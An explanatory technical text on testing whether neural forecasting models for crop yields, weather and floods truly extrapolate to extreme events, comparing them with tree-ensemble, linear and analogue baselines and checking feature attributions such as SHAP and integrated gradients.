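An evaluator can learn more about how a model makes its forecasts by giving the same task to simpler models, whose behaviour outside the training data is known in advance, than from the model's score alone. Tree ensembles are especially useful because they predict well when new cases resemble old ones, need little computation to train, and stop responding to an input once it passes its highest or lowest training value. If a neural network forecasts an extreme event no better than a tree ensemble, the forecast is no evidence that the network does more than average past outcomes. If the network does much better, it must be doing something else, but it may only be extending a linear trend.

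### Why a random forest stays within past outcomes

A decision tree's prediction, the average outcome in the group or leaf where the new case lands, is also a weighted average of all *n* training outcomes:

T(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

If the leaf holds ten cases, each of them has a weight of 1/10 and every other case has a weight of zero. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. A forest averages many trees, which amounts to averaging their weights, so the forest's weights are never negative and add up to 1 as well. It follows that

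lowest *y* in training ≤ forest's prediction ≤ highest *y* in training

Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, derive this limit and describe its effect on forecasts of Iowa corn yields. For 2015, their forest's root-mean-square error was just over 10% higher than that of ordinary linear regression. They give two reasons why forests predict these yields poorly. In some years the weather was hotter and drier than anything in the training data. Yields also rise over time as seed and technology improve, and a forest cannot predict a record harvest even when the trend implies one.

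The limit applies to whatever quantity the forest predicts. Suppose the worst past harvest was 80 bushels per acre when a normal one was 110, a loss of 27%. A forest trained on bushels can predict as little as 80. A forest trained on the percentage of normal yield cannot predict a loss above 27%, so once the normal yield has risen to 160 bushels, it cannot predict less than about 116. An evaluator who uses a forest as a control should therefore train it on the same form of the outcome as the model under test.

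### Why boosted trees are flat without being bounded

Boosted trees instead add corrections to a starting value *c*, keeping a fraction η of each:

f(x) = c + η × [T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_K(x)]

*Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) fits forests in sequence and points out that a forest's output stays within the range of the values it trains on. In boosting, each forest trains on the errors left by earlier stages, so the limit applies to each correction and not to the total prediction.

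The sum of boosted trees can fall outside the range of past outcomes. Suppose the training data contain ordinary seasons with 150 bushels, hot seasons with 130 and dry seasons with 130, but no season that was both hot and dry. If each boosted tree has only one split, some trees subtract for heat and others for dryness, and after enough rounds each effect comes to 20 bushels. For a hot, dry season the model subtracts both and predicts 110, which is less than any harvest in the training data, whereas a random forest could not predict less than 130.

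Boosted trees still give a constant prediction when a single driver moves beyond its training range. Each split lies between two training values, so the highest split on heat is below the heat of the hottest training season. Any hotter season falls on the same side of every split as the hottest training season. If the other inputs are unchanged, every tree therefore gives the same output for both seasons, and so does the sum of the trees. Boosted trees can, however, respond to a new combination of heat and dryness.

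Some models that contain trees can predict values outside the training range. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees set the parameters of a forecasting equation, which can produce values outside that range even though each parameter stays within its own. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) uses boosted trees to set the parameters of a distribution from extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of values beyond the largest one observed. An evaluator who wants a control whose predictions stay flat outside the training range has to check that the leaves predict constant values of the target.

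### A worked example with heat and yield

Suppose corn yields 100 units at any heat up to 5, then loses 8 units for each unit of heat above 5. The training seasons are spread evenly between heat 0 and heat 8. The test season reaches heat 11, where the true yield is 100 − 8 × 6 = 52.

The lowest training yield is 76, at heat 8, so a forest cannot predict less than 76. In practice it would predict slightly more, because the last leaf of each tree averages several hot seasons. If those leaves cover heat 7.5 to 8, the prediction is 78.

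A straight line fitted to all the data passes through the average heat of 4 and the average yield of 95.5, with a slope of about −2.53. At heat 11 it predicts

95.5 − 2.53 × 7 ≈ 77.8

The linear model's slope is far too shallow because five eighths of the training seasons fall in the range where heat does no harm. Although the model can extrapolate, it does hardly better than the forest here. A neural network that has learned the bend at 5 and continues the last slope predicts 52.

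Suppose instead that losses stop at heat 8, perhaps because farmers irrigate when it is hotter than that, so the true yield at heat 11 is 76. The training data and all the predictions are the same as before.

| Model | Prediction at heat 11 | Error if losses continue (truth 52) | Error if losses stop (truth 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76 or slightly more | 24 or slightly more | 0 or slightly more |
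| Straight line | 77.8 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Continuation of the last slope | 52 | 0 | −24 |

The forest is now right and the network is wrong. Neither model's success shows that it has learned the mechanism, because the training data contain no information about what happens between heat 8 and heat 11. Each model succeeds when the crop's response to heat happens to match the model's built-in way of extrapolating. An evaluator needs test cases at several levels of heat, or independent knowledge of how heat damages the crop, to tell whether a model has learned that response or was right by luck.

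Cinbarcı and Kalaycıoğlu (2026), in *Forecasting Land Art Under Climate Scenarios*, use a forest and a linear model together as a warning system. They used 42 years of satellite images to project the visual complexity of Spiral Jetty, a land artwork in Utah's Great Salt Lake, to 2030 and 2050. The forest's projections were nearly the same for all three emissions scenarios. The linear model projected a negative entropy by 2050, which is impossible for an image. They treat disagreement between the two models as a sign that a scenario lies outside the historical data, and agreement as a sign that the prediction is robust. Disagreement is a good warning, but the models can also agree when both are wrong. In the heat example, the forest and the line differ by less than two units and can both be wrong by about 25.

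### The 2012 drought as a real comparison

Gupta and colleagues' study of the 2012 drought is the closest real counterpart to this example. They trained their models to predict county yields from 16 weather variables, using harvests from 1980 to 2011, and scored them by R², which has the same formula as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency used for river flow. A score of zero is harder to reach than it looks, because it requires doing as well as a forecast that gives every county the actual average yield of 2012. In the table, errors are in bushels per acre, and the spread is their standard deviation.

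| Model | R² | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.14 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 32.6 |
| Boosted trees | 0.22 | 36.1 | 17.1 | 31.8 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.38 | 32.1 | −7.3 | 31.3 |
| Lasso (linear) | 0.41 | 31.4 | 3.1 | 31.2 |
| Support vector (linear) | 0.42 | 31.2 | −4.1 | 30.9 |
| Huber regression (linear) | 0.43 | 30.9 | −0.4 | 30.9 |
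| VITA | 0.56 | 27.1 | 4.2 | 26.8 |

In the drought, VITA explains four times as much of the variation as the forest, but some linear models achieve much of the same improvement without a large neural network. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight than ordinary regression does, achieves about 70% of it. A different method built on linear regression scored 0.49 when the researchers kept only the dryness of the air and evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants lose to the air) as inputs and gave past extreme years extra influence. But another linear model, a version of lasso designed for extremes that gives the largest errors more weight, scored only 0.05.

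The error columns help to explain the trees' low scores. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the square of the spread of the errors. Subtracting each model's average error from its predictions raises the forest's R² from 0.14 to about 0.36 and the boosted trees' from 0.22 to about 0.39, close to the linear models. The trees were therefore nearly as good as the linear models at predicting which counties would suffer most, but mainly misjudged the overall level of the 2012 harvest. VITA's lead over the linear models is different, because its errors also vary less from county to county.

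#### The direction of the trees' error

Tree models whose predictions level off in a record drought would be expected to get the overall level wrong by predicting too much corn. However, Gupta and colleagues define the error as observed minus predicted yield and state that a positive average means underprediction. Read literally, the forest's +19.3 means that it predicted about 19 bushels too little.

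The sign in the table may be reversed. If it is correct, the trees failed for another reason, plausibly the rise in yields over time. The droughts of 1983 and 1988 brought much smaller national harvests than 2012 did, because seed and farming methods were less advanced. A forest that matched the weather of 2012 to those years would predict too low a yield. With either sign, the lowest yield in the training data probably didn't limit the forest's predictions in most counties, since the record already contained worse harvests than 2012's. Comparing the forest's average prediction with the average 2012 yield would show whether it predicted too high or too low.

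#### What VITA's lead shows

If VITA's advantage came from a better response to drought, its lead should be larger in the 2012 drought than in a normal year. Gupta and colleagues tested lasso and VITA on 2013, which they treat as normal. VITA led lasso by 0.18 in 2013 (0.58 against 0.40) and by 0.15 in 2012. This suggests that VITA is a better yield model in general, with no special advantage in drought. The study gives no 2013 results for the trees, so we can't tell whether their weakness was specific to drought.

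VITA also had more detailed inputs than the simpler models. It received several years of weekly weather, while they received summary statistics for three-month windows, such as averages and extremes. A model can appear to extrapolate better just because its inputs show more precisely when the heat arrived.

The model also has the advantage of pretraining on weather data that run to 2022. *VITA* (Hasan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2025), which introduced the model, measured how much pretraining helps on five extreme corn years. Averaged over 27 settings, R² was 0.47 without pretraining, 0.63 with weather from Central and South America alone, and 0.70 with US weather added. Most of the gain therefore did not require US weather. Part of the gain was in reliability across settings, since the best single setting without pretraining reached 0.67. The cleanest check would be to end the pretraining data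 in 2011, which neither study reports doing.

A more serious concern is that the modified VITA that Gupta and colleagues built for the drought may have been trained on data from 2012, the test year. They describe giving 2012 a weight of 5 in training, but their list of settings mentions only earlier drought years, with a weight of 3. If the 2012 harvests were used in training, the modified model's result is not a forecast. The main result does not depend on this, because the unmodified VITA scored almost the same.

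Hasan and colleagues' results also show that an average over "extreme years" can hide much weaker performance in a single year. VITA's R² was 0.73 over the five years but 0.48 for 2012 alone. The five years included 2004, 2009 and 2014, when harvests were unusually good.

### How neural networks extrapolate

Tree ensembles' predictions follow a known shape outside the training data. Neural networks' predictions follow no single shape there, but two lines of research describe common patterns.

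The linear continuation that Xu and colleagues observed in ReLU networks has a theorem behind it. Xu and colleagues consider a very wide network with two layers and follow its predictions outwards from the origin in a fixed direction *v*. If the inputs are differences from normal, the origin is a normal season, and a direction might be "two units of heat for every unit of dryness". At a point *t* steps out, moving a further distance *h* changes the prediction by

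f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ≈ β_v × h

The slope β_v is constant for that direction, and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The researchers proved this only for an idealised network, but they observed the same behaviour in experiments with networks of various depths and widths.

Extrapolating in a straight line helps only if the slope is right. If the true relation is linear, a second theorem guarantees that the network learns the right slope, provided there are enough training data and they extend in every direction from the origin. Climate records often don't meet this condition. If every hot season in the record was also dry, the data contain nothing in the hot, wet direction, and the network's slope there may be wrong even if the real response is linear.

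The activation function also affects how a network extrapolates. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the function they were learning. Networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, could continue a tanh curve but not other curves. In the heat example, a network that levels off would predict well if losses stopped rising at heat 8, but because of its activation function rather than anything it had learned about corn.

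Developers can also build the bend into the inputs. If the input is the amount of heat above 5, yield is a linear function of it, and simple linear regression predicts 52 at heat 11. Matching this regression doesn't show that a complex network has learned more than a designer who knows the threshold could build into a linear model.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a different pattern in networks with many inputs. As images and texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best single answer a model could give without using its input. For a model trained on squared error, this is the average training outcome. In the heat example it would be 95.5, a worse prediction than the forest's.

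The network's output drifts because training tunes each layer to a limited set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constants dominate the output. Kang and colleagues tested for this drift on eight datasets and found it in most settings, with exceptions such as inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

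*Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (Numata and Tanaka, 2020) illustrates the same behaviour with support vector regression, a simpler model. In its common nonlinear form, support vector regression predicts with a constant plus a sum of bell-shaped functions centred on training cases. Far from all the training cases, these functions fall to nearly zero, so the prediction approaches the constant.

The two findings can both hold because they concern different kinds of novelty. Xu and colleagues made familiar patterns larger, whereas Kang and colleagues used unfamiliar ones (rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches). A drought that follows the usual sequence of weather but is more intense is closer to the first kind, while a storm whose arrangement of wind and moisture is absent from the training data is closer to the second. Neither group tested weather or crop models, so an evaluator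 should check whether the findings apply to them.

### Failures that flat predictions do not explain

Tree ensembles are known to extrapolate poorly, and researchers sometimes blame this weakness too quickly. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) compared boosted trees with three neural networks. One task was to predict how many minutes a mobile-network cell should be allowed to stay inactive before an alarm goes off. The neural networks had R² values between 0.70 and 0.85, while the boosted trees had an R² of −113. The paper attributes the failure to extrapolation because one input reached 15.3 on the most stressful test day, more than twice its training maximum of 7.5.

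The errors do not fit that explanation. The boosted trees had a mean absolute error of 143.3 minutes and a root-mean-square error of 144.0 minutes, which can be this close only if nearly all the errors are about the same size. If the trees had been accurate on two of the three test days and badly wrong on the third, with equal numbers of cases each day, the root-mean-square error would have been about 1.7 times the mean absolute error. The researchers had also limited the test inputs to the training range before making predictions.

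The spread in the size of the errors was only about 13 minutes, almost the same as the spread of the correct answers. If the errors all had the same sign, the trees were giving nearly the same prediction for every case. A fault that affected all three days, such as a wrongly scaled input, would explain this better than one extreme day would. The case is therefore poor evidence about extrapolation, although an input at twice its training maximum is a problem for any tree ensemble.

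A weather contest gives a fairer example of neural networks beating trees in unfamiliar conditions. Contestants predicted temperatures from 123 inputs, including the forecasts of three physical models. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates, and the test data added snowy and polar ones from a later period. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) reports that the winning group of 20 neural networks had an error score of 1.141, compared with 1.335 for the organisers' boosted trees (lower is better). The score also depends on how well a model's uncertainty estimates identify its less reliable predictions.

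Bondarenko argues that trees lose to networks partly because they cannot extrapolate. However, the winning entry first sorted each input into bins, which put any value above the training range in the same bin as the highest training values. Its network therefore could not extrapolate along that input, and a version without the bins scored practically the same (1.142). The networks must have gained their advantage in some other way, perhaps by combining the inputs better. The margin may also partly reflect tuning effort, because the organisers' trees were only a starting point for contestants and finished 55th of 73 entries.

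### A ladder of baselines

An evaluator can rule out more explanations with a series of baselines, each adding one ability, than with a single comparison. The table gives predictions for the heat example, where the true value is 52 if losses continue.

| Baseline | How it predicts | Prediction at heat 11 | What beating it on held-out extremes shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | Uses the average outcome for the place and season, adjusted for any long-term trend | 95.5 | The model gets useful information from its inputs |
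| Nearest analogue | Copies the outcome of the most similar past case | 76 | The model does more than look up one case |
| Tree ensemble | Combines averages over groups of past cases | 76 to 78 | Flat averaging does not explain the result |
| Linear model | Applies one slope to each input | 77.8 | One constant slope per input does not explain it |
| Trees with a linear part | Continues a trend and adds learned bends | 68 or 52, depending on the design | Simple continuation of a learned trend is an unlikely explanation |
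| Process model | Solves equations for crop growth, river flow or air motion | Depends on the equations | The model is more accurate than physical knowledge in its current coded form |

The order of the baselines is only a rough guide to how hard they are to beat. In this example, the straight line does slightly worse than the best possible forest, and a model can beat one baseline while losing to an apparently simpler one. The evaluator should therefore report the results for every baseline.

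If crop yields have risen, climatology based on an old average is too low, and a model could beat it just by following the improvement in technology. Adjusting climatology for the trend, using only the training years, removes this advantage.

Analogues can be a strong competitor to a neural network. *Extreme heatwave sampling and prediction with analog Markov chain* (2023) uses similar past weather to estimate the probability of long heatwaves in France and Scandinavia. A neural network gave better probabilities when it was trained on hundreds of years of simulated weather. Observed records are much shorter, so an evaluator should not assume that a network would have the same advantage on real data. If a network does worse than analogues, that suggests it has not made good use of even the familiar cases. A better score than analogues means less if the evaluator measured similarity poorly,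 for example by giving winter rain as much weight as July heat.

Trees with a linear part are the most useful baseline for testing whether a neural network only continues a trend. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu first fit a linear model, then train a forest on its errors and add the two predictions. In the heat example, the line predicts 85.4 at heat 8, which is 9.4 too high. The forest learns this error and applies the same correction at higher heat, so the combined prediction at heat 11 is 77.8 − 9.4 = 68.4. This is more accurate than the forest or the line alone, but it still follows the line's wrong slope.

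Numata and Tanaka fit a separate line within each leaf instead. If one leaf covers the seasons from heat 5 to heat 8, its line has the correct slope and predicts 52. In the example, this baseline extrapolates as well as the neural network, even though it encodes nothing about how plants work. However, a leaf with few cases can produce an unstable slope. When Numata and Tanaka predicted how well 1,290 chemical compounds dissolve in water, their method brought no significant overall improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Each leaf follows the local trend near its data, then returns to a default value further away while its stated uncertainty grows.

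Gupta and colleagues' comparison includes neither kind of hybrid and no process model. The lack of a hybrid matters most, because VITA beat the trees and the linear models separately, but a combination of the two might have matched it. In that case, a linear trend with nonlinear corrections learned from the data would be enough to explain VITA's success in 2012.

Process models provide different evidence because their equations do not depend on past examples of similar events. However, their adjustable parameters and simplifications may be wrong in extreme conditions. The river-flow network that Frame and colleagues trained without large floods outperformed two conventional hydrological models, which shows that it was useful but not whether it had learned the same processes. A comparison is more informative when the network does much worse than a process model only on extremes. For example,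 a network that matches the process model in ordinary seasons but does much worse in the hottest ones has probably missed part of the response to heat.

A model may beat every baseline because the test event was in its training data. A network trained on the 2012 harvests would easily beat the baselines at predicting them, so this comparison is only worth making after the leakage audit is complete.

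### Making the comparison fair

The forest and the linear model should receive the same information as the network, including any weekly weather, soil type and location. Simple models often cannot make good use of thousands of raw weekly values, so the evaluator should also give them summaries, such as total heat above a damage threshold in July. To find out whether the network does better because of its inputs or its design, the evaluator can train it a second time on those summaries alone.

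Beating a tree ensemble shows very little about a model if the trees' inputs were badly prepared, as Hasan and colleagues' study illustrates. Their boosted trees received soil data that VITA did not have, and had the same number of settings to choose from (27). They still scored 0.14 on the extreme corn years, against 0.23 for a linear model with a few weather variables that agronomists consider important. In the more ordinary period from 2014 to 2018, the trees scored 0.44 against the linear model's 0.52. Tree ensembles usually do well on familiar conditions, so extrapolation was probably not their only problem. Hasan and colleagues attribute the poor scores to strongly correlated weather inputs and say that the trees need better-prepared ones.

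Equal tuning depends on how settings are chosen as well as how many are tried. Developers often choose them by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding a random part of the training data and predicting it. This rewards accuracy inside the training range. In the heat example, the forest follows the bend, so cross-validation would strongly favour it over the straight line, even though the two are about equally wrong at heat 11. Hiding whole extreme years is better. For example, the evaluator could choose every model's settings by how well they predict 1988 from the other training years, then test once on 2012.

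The years used for tuning must not include the test event. Hasan and colleagues say they optimised their settings for extreme years, which appear to be the same five years they report results for. This probably inflated VITA's R² only slightly, because it averaged 0.70 over all 27 settings and reached 0.73 with the best one. The same practice could inflate the result much more for a model whose accuracy varies more between settings.

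An evaluator should test all the models on the same held-out events, and on more than one if possible. The 2012 comparison covers many counties but only one drought, so the counties are not independent tests. Gupta and colleagues name four earlier years with extreme losses: 1983, 1988, 1993 and 2002. The evaluator could withhold each in turn, retrain every model on the remaining years, and count how often the neural network beats the best simple baseline. This would test whether a model can predict an extreme it has not seen, although training on later years to predict an earlier one is not a realistic forecast. A lead in all four years as well as 2012 would be much stronger evidence than a difference of 0.13 in R² between VITA and Huber regression in 2012 alone.

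## Testing whether the prediction depends on the driver

A crop yield model can beat every baseline in a drought and still base its forecast on the wrong inputs. For example, it might predict low yields for the counties that did badly in earlier droughts and hardly use this year's heat and dryness. An evaluator can check for this with feature attributions or by measuring how sensitive the forecast is to each input. Even if the model uses the right driver, its response to that driver also needs the right sign, size and timing.

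### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The gradient is the simplest measure of sensitivity. For a prediction *f* and an input *xᵢ*, it is

gradient = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

The gradient for input *i* is the slope of the prediction as that input changes and the others stay the same. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates the gradients for all inputs at once by working backwards from the output.

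A gradient describes small changes around one case. It does not divide up the difference between that case and a normal one. Integrated gradients does this by moving in a straight line from a baseline *x′*, such as a normal season, to the case *x*. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

SHAP, as explained earlier, averages an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. The resulting shares are called Shapley values, and the one for input *i* is

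SHAPᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of inputs that excludes *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *f(S)* is the prediction when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.

Suppose a model predicts corn yield from heat *h* and dryness *d*, both measured as departures from normal:

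yield = 150 − 4h − 2d − hd

For a season with *h* = 3 and *d* = 2, the model predicts 150 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 128 bushels, which is 22 fewer than in a normal season.

- **Gradient.** The slope for heat is −4 − d = −6 bushels per unit, and the slope for dryness is −2 − h = −5.
- **Integrated gradients.** On the way from the normal season, the slope for heat goes from −4 to −6 and averages −5, so heat's share is 3 × (−5) = −15. The slope for dryness goes from −2 to −5 and averages −3.5, so its share is 2 × (−3.5) = −7.
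- **SHAP.** Heat lowers the prediction by 12 if dryness is normal and by 18 if dryness is already 2, so its share is −15. Dryness lowers it by 4 or 10, so its share is −7.

The shares from integrated gradients and SHAP add up to the full drop of 22 bushels. A common shortcut, input times gradient, gives −18 and −10, a total of −28, which is too large because the method applies the slope at the end of the path to the whole path. Integrated gradients and SHAP agree exactly in this example, but according to Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, they can differ when inputs interact strongly.

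### The right driver with a flat response

An attribution method can credit the right driver even when the model's prediction no longer changes with it. In the earlier example, corn yields 100 units up to heat 5 and loses 8 for each further unit of heat. A random forest trained on heat 0 to 8 predicts 78 for any hotter season. Heat is the only input, so SHAP attributes to it the whole difference between this prediction and the baseline, which is the average training yield of 95.5.

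| Heat | True yield if losses continue | Forest's prediction | True effect of heat | SHAP value of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76 | 78 | −19.5 | −17.5 |
| 11 | 52 | 78 | −43.5 | −17.5 |
| 14 | 28 | 78 | −67.5 | −17.5 |

In every row, SHAP correctly attributes the low yield to heat, with the right sign. At heat 8, the size of the attribution is also nearly right. Above heat 8, the SHAP value stays the same because it measures how far the prediction is from the baseline, and the prediction no longer changes.

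The gradient would reveal the problem, because the forest's slope is exactly zero beyond the last split on heat. A neural network that levels off would also combine a large SHAP value with a slope near zero. An evaluator should compute both the SHAP value and the slope, and compare SHAP values at several strengths of the driver. The flat response is easier to miss in a model with many inputs, because a hotter season usually has other unusual inputs whose contributions may still be growing.

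### A procedure for testing dependence

1. Before computing anything, write down which input should drive the forecast, in which direction, where, and how long before the outcome. For corn, dry air in the vulnerable weeks of summer should lower the yield of the same county. Also name an input that should not matter.
2. Compute attributions for the extreme event and for many ordinary cases from the same places and time of year, using the same baseline. Keep the signs, because averaging absolute values would hide an input that pushes the forecast the wrong way.
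3. Plot the driver's contribution against its strength, in units of the outcome, such as bushels. The contribution should grow as the driver strengthens and bend where the real response bends. A percentage share is less reliable, because it can also rise when the other contributions shrink.
4. Change the driver slightly, run the model again, and check that the prediction moves as the gradient implies.
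5. Repeat the analysis on networks trained from different random seeds and with more than one attribution method.
6. Train the same kind of model on shuffled outcomes and repeat the analysis. For crop yields, shuffle whole years, so that neighbouring counties keep their shared good and bad harvests. If the driver's contribution is no larger than in the shuffled models, it is not evidence of a learned relation. With 19 shuffled models, the real one would come out on top by luck only 1 time in 20.

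Writing down the prediction beforehand matters because people can explain almost any attribution afterwards. Pellicer-Valero, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Earth Surface Forecasting under Extreme Events*, trained a network to predict vegetation greenness five days ahead from satellite images, weather and land cover. They applied integrated gradients to its predictions for 24 small areas during the South American heatwave and drought of October 2020, and for the same areas exactly one year earlier.

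In the ordinary year, the most important weather inputs were the usual temperature and air pressure for the season. During the event, they were unusual values of evaporation and of latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries away from the ground. The network therefore relied more on current conditions and less on seasonal averages during the event, which is encouraging, and it also predicted the loss of greenness well.

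Other results are harder to interpret. One type of natural vegetation raised the predicted greenness in the ordinary year and lowered it during the event. Pellicer-Valero and colleagues suggest the vegetation may have died. In one area they examined closely, the current weather mattered just before the event but lost its importance during it. They acknowledge that they could not always connect the attributions to what scientists know about vegetation. If they had written down the expected signs in advance, they could have counted each of these results as a success or a failure. They also used only one ordinary year for comparison, which cannot show how much the attributions vary between ordinary years.

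### Correlated inputs

Evaporation and latent heat flux are almost the same quantity in different units, so the way an attribution divides the credit between them means very little. The same problem affects inputs that merely tend to occur together. Suppose every hot season in the training data was equally dry, so that *h* always equals *d*, and each unit of both costs 10 bushels. Three models fit these data perfectly:

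| Model | Share of heat at h = 3, d = 3 | Share of dryness | Prediction for a hot season with normal moisture (h = 3, d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 − 10h | −30 | 0 | 120 |
| 150 − 10d | 0 | −30 | 150 |
| 150 − 5h − 5d | −15 | −15 | 135 |

Each attribution correctly describes its model. The attributions differ because the data do not determine which input causes the damage, so training from different seeds can produce any of the three. An evaluator can take this disagreement as a sign that the models' predictions will also differ for a season that is hot but not dry, or dry but not hot.

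Reporting one share for heat and dryness together gives a stable answer of −30, but it no longer identifies the driver. Removing correlated inputs has a similar drawback. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon weather systems that dropped inputs until every remaining pair had a correlation below 0.5. If an evaluator drops dryness in the example above, heat is assigned the whole share, whether or not it harms the crop.

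### Baselines and impossible weather

A share also depends on the baseline. In the worked example, dryness had a share of −7 relative to a normal season. If the baseline is instead an earlier drought with *h* = 2 and *d* = 2, the model predicts 134 for the baseline and 128 for the new season. Heat then gets the whole difference of −6 and dryness gets zero, because the two seasons were equally dry.

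Higgs and colleagues report that Mamalakis and colleagues found the same effect in a network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With 0 °C everywhere as the baseline, the attributions for 2022 were highest in the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, they highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, and each result is correct for its own baseline. For an extreme event, the best baseline is usually the normal conditions for that place and time of year, and the evaluator should report which baseline was used.

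Integrated gradients and SHAP also run the model on cases that may never occur. To find the effect of heat alone, SHAP may combine the temperatures of a record heatwave with the soil moisture and air pressure of a cool, wet week. The network had no such weather in its training data, so its output can be arbitrary, but that output still counts towards the final shares. Integrated gradients has a milder form of the problem, because a state halfway between two real weather maps need not be physically possible. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic weather and climate models. Changing groups of inputs together, such as all the variables of one weather system, reduces the risk.

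### Plausible maps from untrained models

Attribution maps can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones and recomputed the maps. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map because they mostly traced the edges in the picture, while the maps from plain gradients changed. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, and the last step in the procedure above comes from that test.

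The test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still be bad. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) points out that uninformative noise passes easily, because it also changes when the weights change.

Weather models need this random-weights control as much as image networks do, because weather maps already contain storms, coastlines and seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, searched for recurring patterns inside GraphCast and found many with daily and yearly cycles. They found such cycles in a GraphCast with random weights too, so the cycles came at least partly from the input data. The researchers judged by eye that the trained model's patterns looked more like real weather, while the random model's mainly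 marked fixed regions of the globe.

### Convection, where the true sensitivity is known

All the checks so far examine the model alone. A stronger test compares its sensitivity with the true system's sensitivity, which requires a system whose equations are known. Chen and colleagues used such a system, their simulated layer of heated fluid in which warm plumes rise and cold ones sink. They trained their four networks on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. Two of the networks, FNO and AFNO, break the flow down into waves, while Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB learn which parts of the flow to combine.

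The researchers asked how the average temperature of a small target region, 20 steps ahead, depends on the temperature and motion of the fluid at earlier times. They obtained the true answer from an adjoint, a program that carries the derivatives of the physical equations backwards in time. For the networks they used backpropagation. Two scores compare a network's sensitivities *ĝ* with the true ones *g*:

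cosine similarity = (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ| |g|)

relative error = |ĝ − g| / |g|

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores overall size, which the relative error takes into account.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
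| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

Even after 100 steps, the networks' average forecast error stayed below about 12% of the size of the flow, and IFactFormer-RB's stayed below 6%. Their sensitivity maps were far less accurate. Three of the four networks had a relative error above 1, which is the error a map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have.

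In one test case, the true temperature sensitivity formed a continuous band upstream of the target, along the side of a plume that later moved into the target region. Swin Transformer's sensitivity map broke this band into patches of opposite sign and exaggerated the values close to the target. The network could forecast the plume's arrival, but its gradients did not correctly show which earlier changes would have altered the temperature there.

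A simple curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x* and a model has learned

y = x + 0.01 sin(300x)

The model's predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 3 cos(300x), which ranges from −2 to 4 when it should always be 1. Training on forecast error penalises the small error in its predictions but not the large error in its slope.

The gradients might also have been misleading because they apply only to very small changes. Chen and colleagues therefore added disturbances of various sizes to the starting state and ran the networks and the simulation again. Each network responded much as its own gradients implied, so the gradients accurately described the networks, but the networks responded incorrectly. IFactFormer-RB's response was closest to the simulation's at every size of disturbance, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer.

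This is strong evidence that forecast accuracy does not guarantee correct sensitivities. Accuracy is still relevant, because the network with the best forecasts also had the best sensitivities, but four networks are too few to estimate how closely the two are usually related. The researchers offer some hypotheses about why the architectures performed differently, but say they would need controlled experiments to test them. The test flows were similar to those in the training data, so IFactFormer-RB's good result does not show that its sensitivities would be correct under stronger heating.

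### What different methods measure in the Lorenz system

Higgs and colleagues used a much smaller system to compare attribution methods with each other. The Lorenz-63 system, a drastic simplification of convection from 1963, has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. Small changes to the state have little effect while it is on a lobe, but between the lobes they can determine which one it enters next. The researchers trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).

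They then applied seven methods to the network and computed the corresponding reference quantities directly from the equations. The results fell into three families: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and methods with an explicit baseline, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Each family agreed best with its own reference. For the two families that divide a prediction into shares, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with their own reference, leaving out one variant, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's. Comparing signs was a less demanding test, since they agreed in 90 to 100% of cases with the right reference and still in 65 to 76% with the wrong one.

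A gradient and a SHAP value measure different things, so they can rank the inputs differently without either being wrong. An evaluator learns little when integrated gradients and SHAP agree, because the two methods measure nearly the same thing, and learns more when networks trained from different seeds agree.

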